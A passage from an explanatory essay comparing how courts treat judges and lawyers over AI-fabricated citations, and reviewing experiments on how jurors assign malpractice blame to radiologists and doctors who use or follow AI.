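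Part of the difference comes from the judge's role. Rule 11 covers papers that people present to a court, not rulings, which a party can appeal or ask the judge to correct. Judges also need protection from personal penalties for their decisions, since losing parties would otherwise use the threat to pressure them. But a faulty ruling binds people as soon as the judge issues it, so an error in a ruling can do more harm than one in a brief.

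A difference in how much lawyers and judges must explain is much harder to justify. Judge Manasco gave the *Johnson* lawyers a weekend to account for their citations, and Lunsford was punished for having his name on filings he had not checked. A judge who signs a clerk's draft without checking the cases it cites has made much the same mistake, and should at least have to explain promptly and publicly what went wrong, without waiting for a senator to ask.

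### Do people blame a professional more when AI was involved?

Judges give reasons for their sanctions, but they may not notice if the mention of AI itself makes them harsher. Experiments can test for this by changing only the AI's role in a story. Most of the relevant experiments are about doctors.

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, a doctor who interprets scans. In one he had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other an abnormality in the chest. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* gives the number of participants as 1,334, all adults living in the United States. Each read one of five versions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports these results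 for the brain scan:

| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

In the fifth version, the AI found the bleed and participants learned how often its warnings are false. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that this information led them to judge the radiologist less harshly.

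Using AI did not in itself make people blame the radiologist more. Blame did not differ significantly in either lawsuit between the version without AI and the one in which the AI also missed the problem (p = 0.33 and 0.77). People blamed him more when the AI found the problem he had missed.

The same group later tested whether the way the radiologist works affects whether people hold him liable. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 participants and a similar brain scan. Nearly 75 percent held the radiologist liable if he had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent if he had read it twice, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

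Another group of experiments is about doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, began this work with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it in the United States and extended it to Germany, with 2,808 people in the final analysis. A cancer patient suffers harm after a doctor gives her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, with or against the AI's recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The American averages were:

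| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. German physicians, whom German courts rely on as experts, also judged a doctor more favorably for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. Every version involved AI, so the results cannot show how people would judge a doctor who had never consulted it.

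These findings apply only partly to lawyers. A lawyer with a fabricated citation is most like the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed, because in both cases the person and the software made the same mistake. But the radiologist had looked at the scan himself, whereas many of the lawyers had not opened the cases. The experiment on reading a scan twice is closer to that problem, and it suggests people care a good deal about whether the professional checked.

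An AI's error rate may also help a radiologist's defence but hurt a lawyer's. Bernstein thinks that people sympathise with a radiologist once they learn that AI is fallible too, but a lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases has more reason to check. The participants were also mostly laypeople, who seem to treat an AI's advice as some support for a decision. But judges decide sanctions, and the judge in *Flowz Digital* gave the lawyer no credit for trusting a reputable legal AI tool.

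In a November 2026 experiment, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 Americans each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a loss of data or a harmful weight-loss plan. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. A third gave the AI some of the blame. When these participants learned that the law does not allow this, they often moved that share to the user and the victim.

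A court cannot sanction a chatbot, so a judge who feels the chatbot deserves some of the blame might shift it to the lawyer who used it, or even to an opponent who failed to notice the fabrications. This is speculation until someone tests it on judges. A direct test would give judges cases with the same false quotation, failure to check and apology, and vary only whether the quotation came from a chatbot or a junior colleague.
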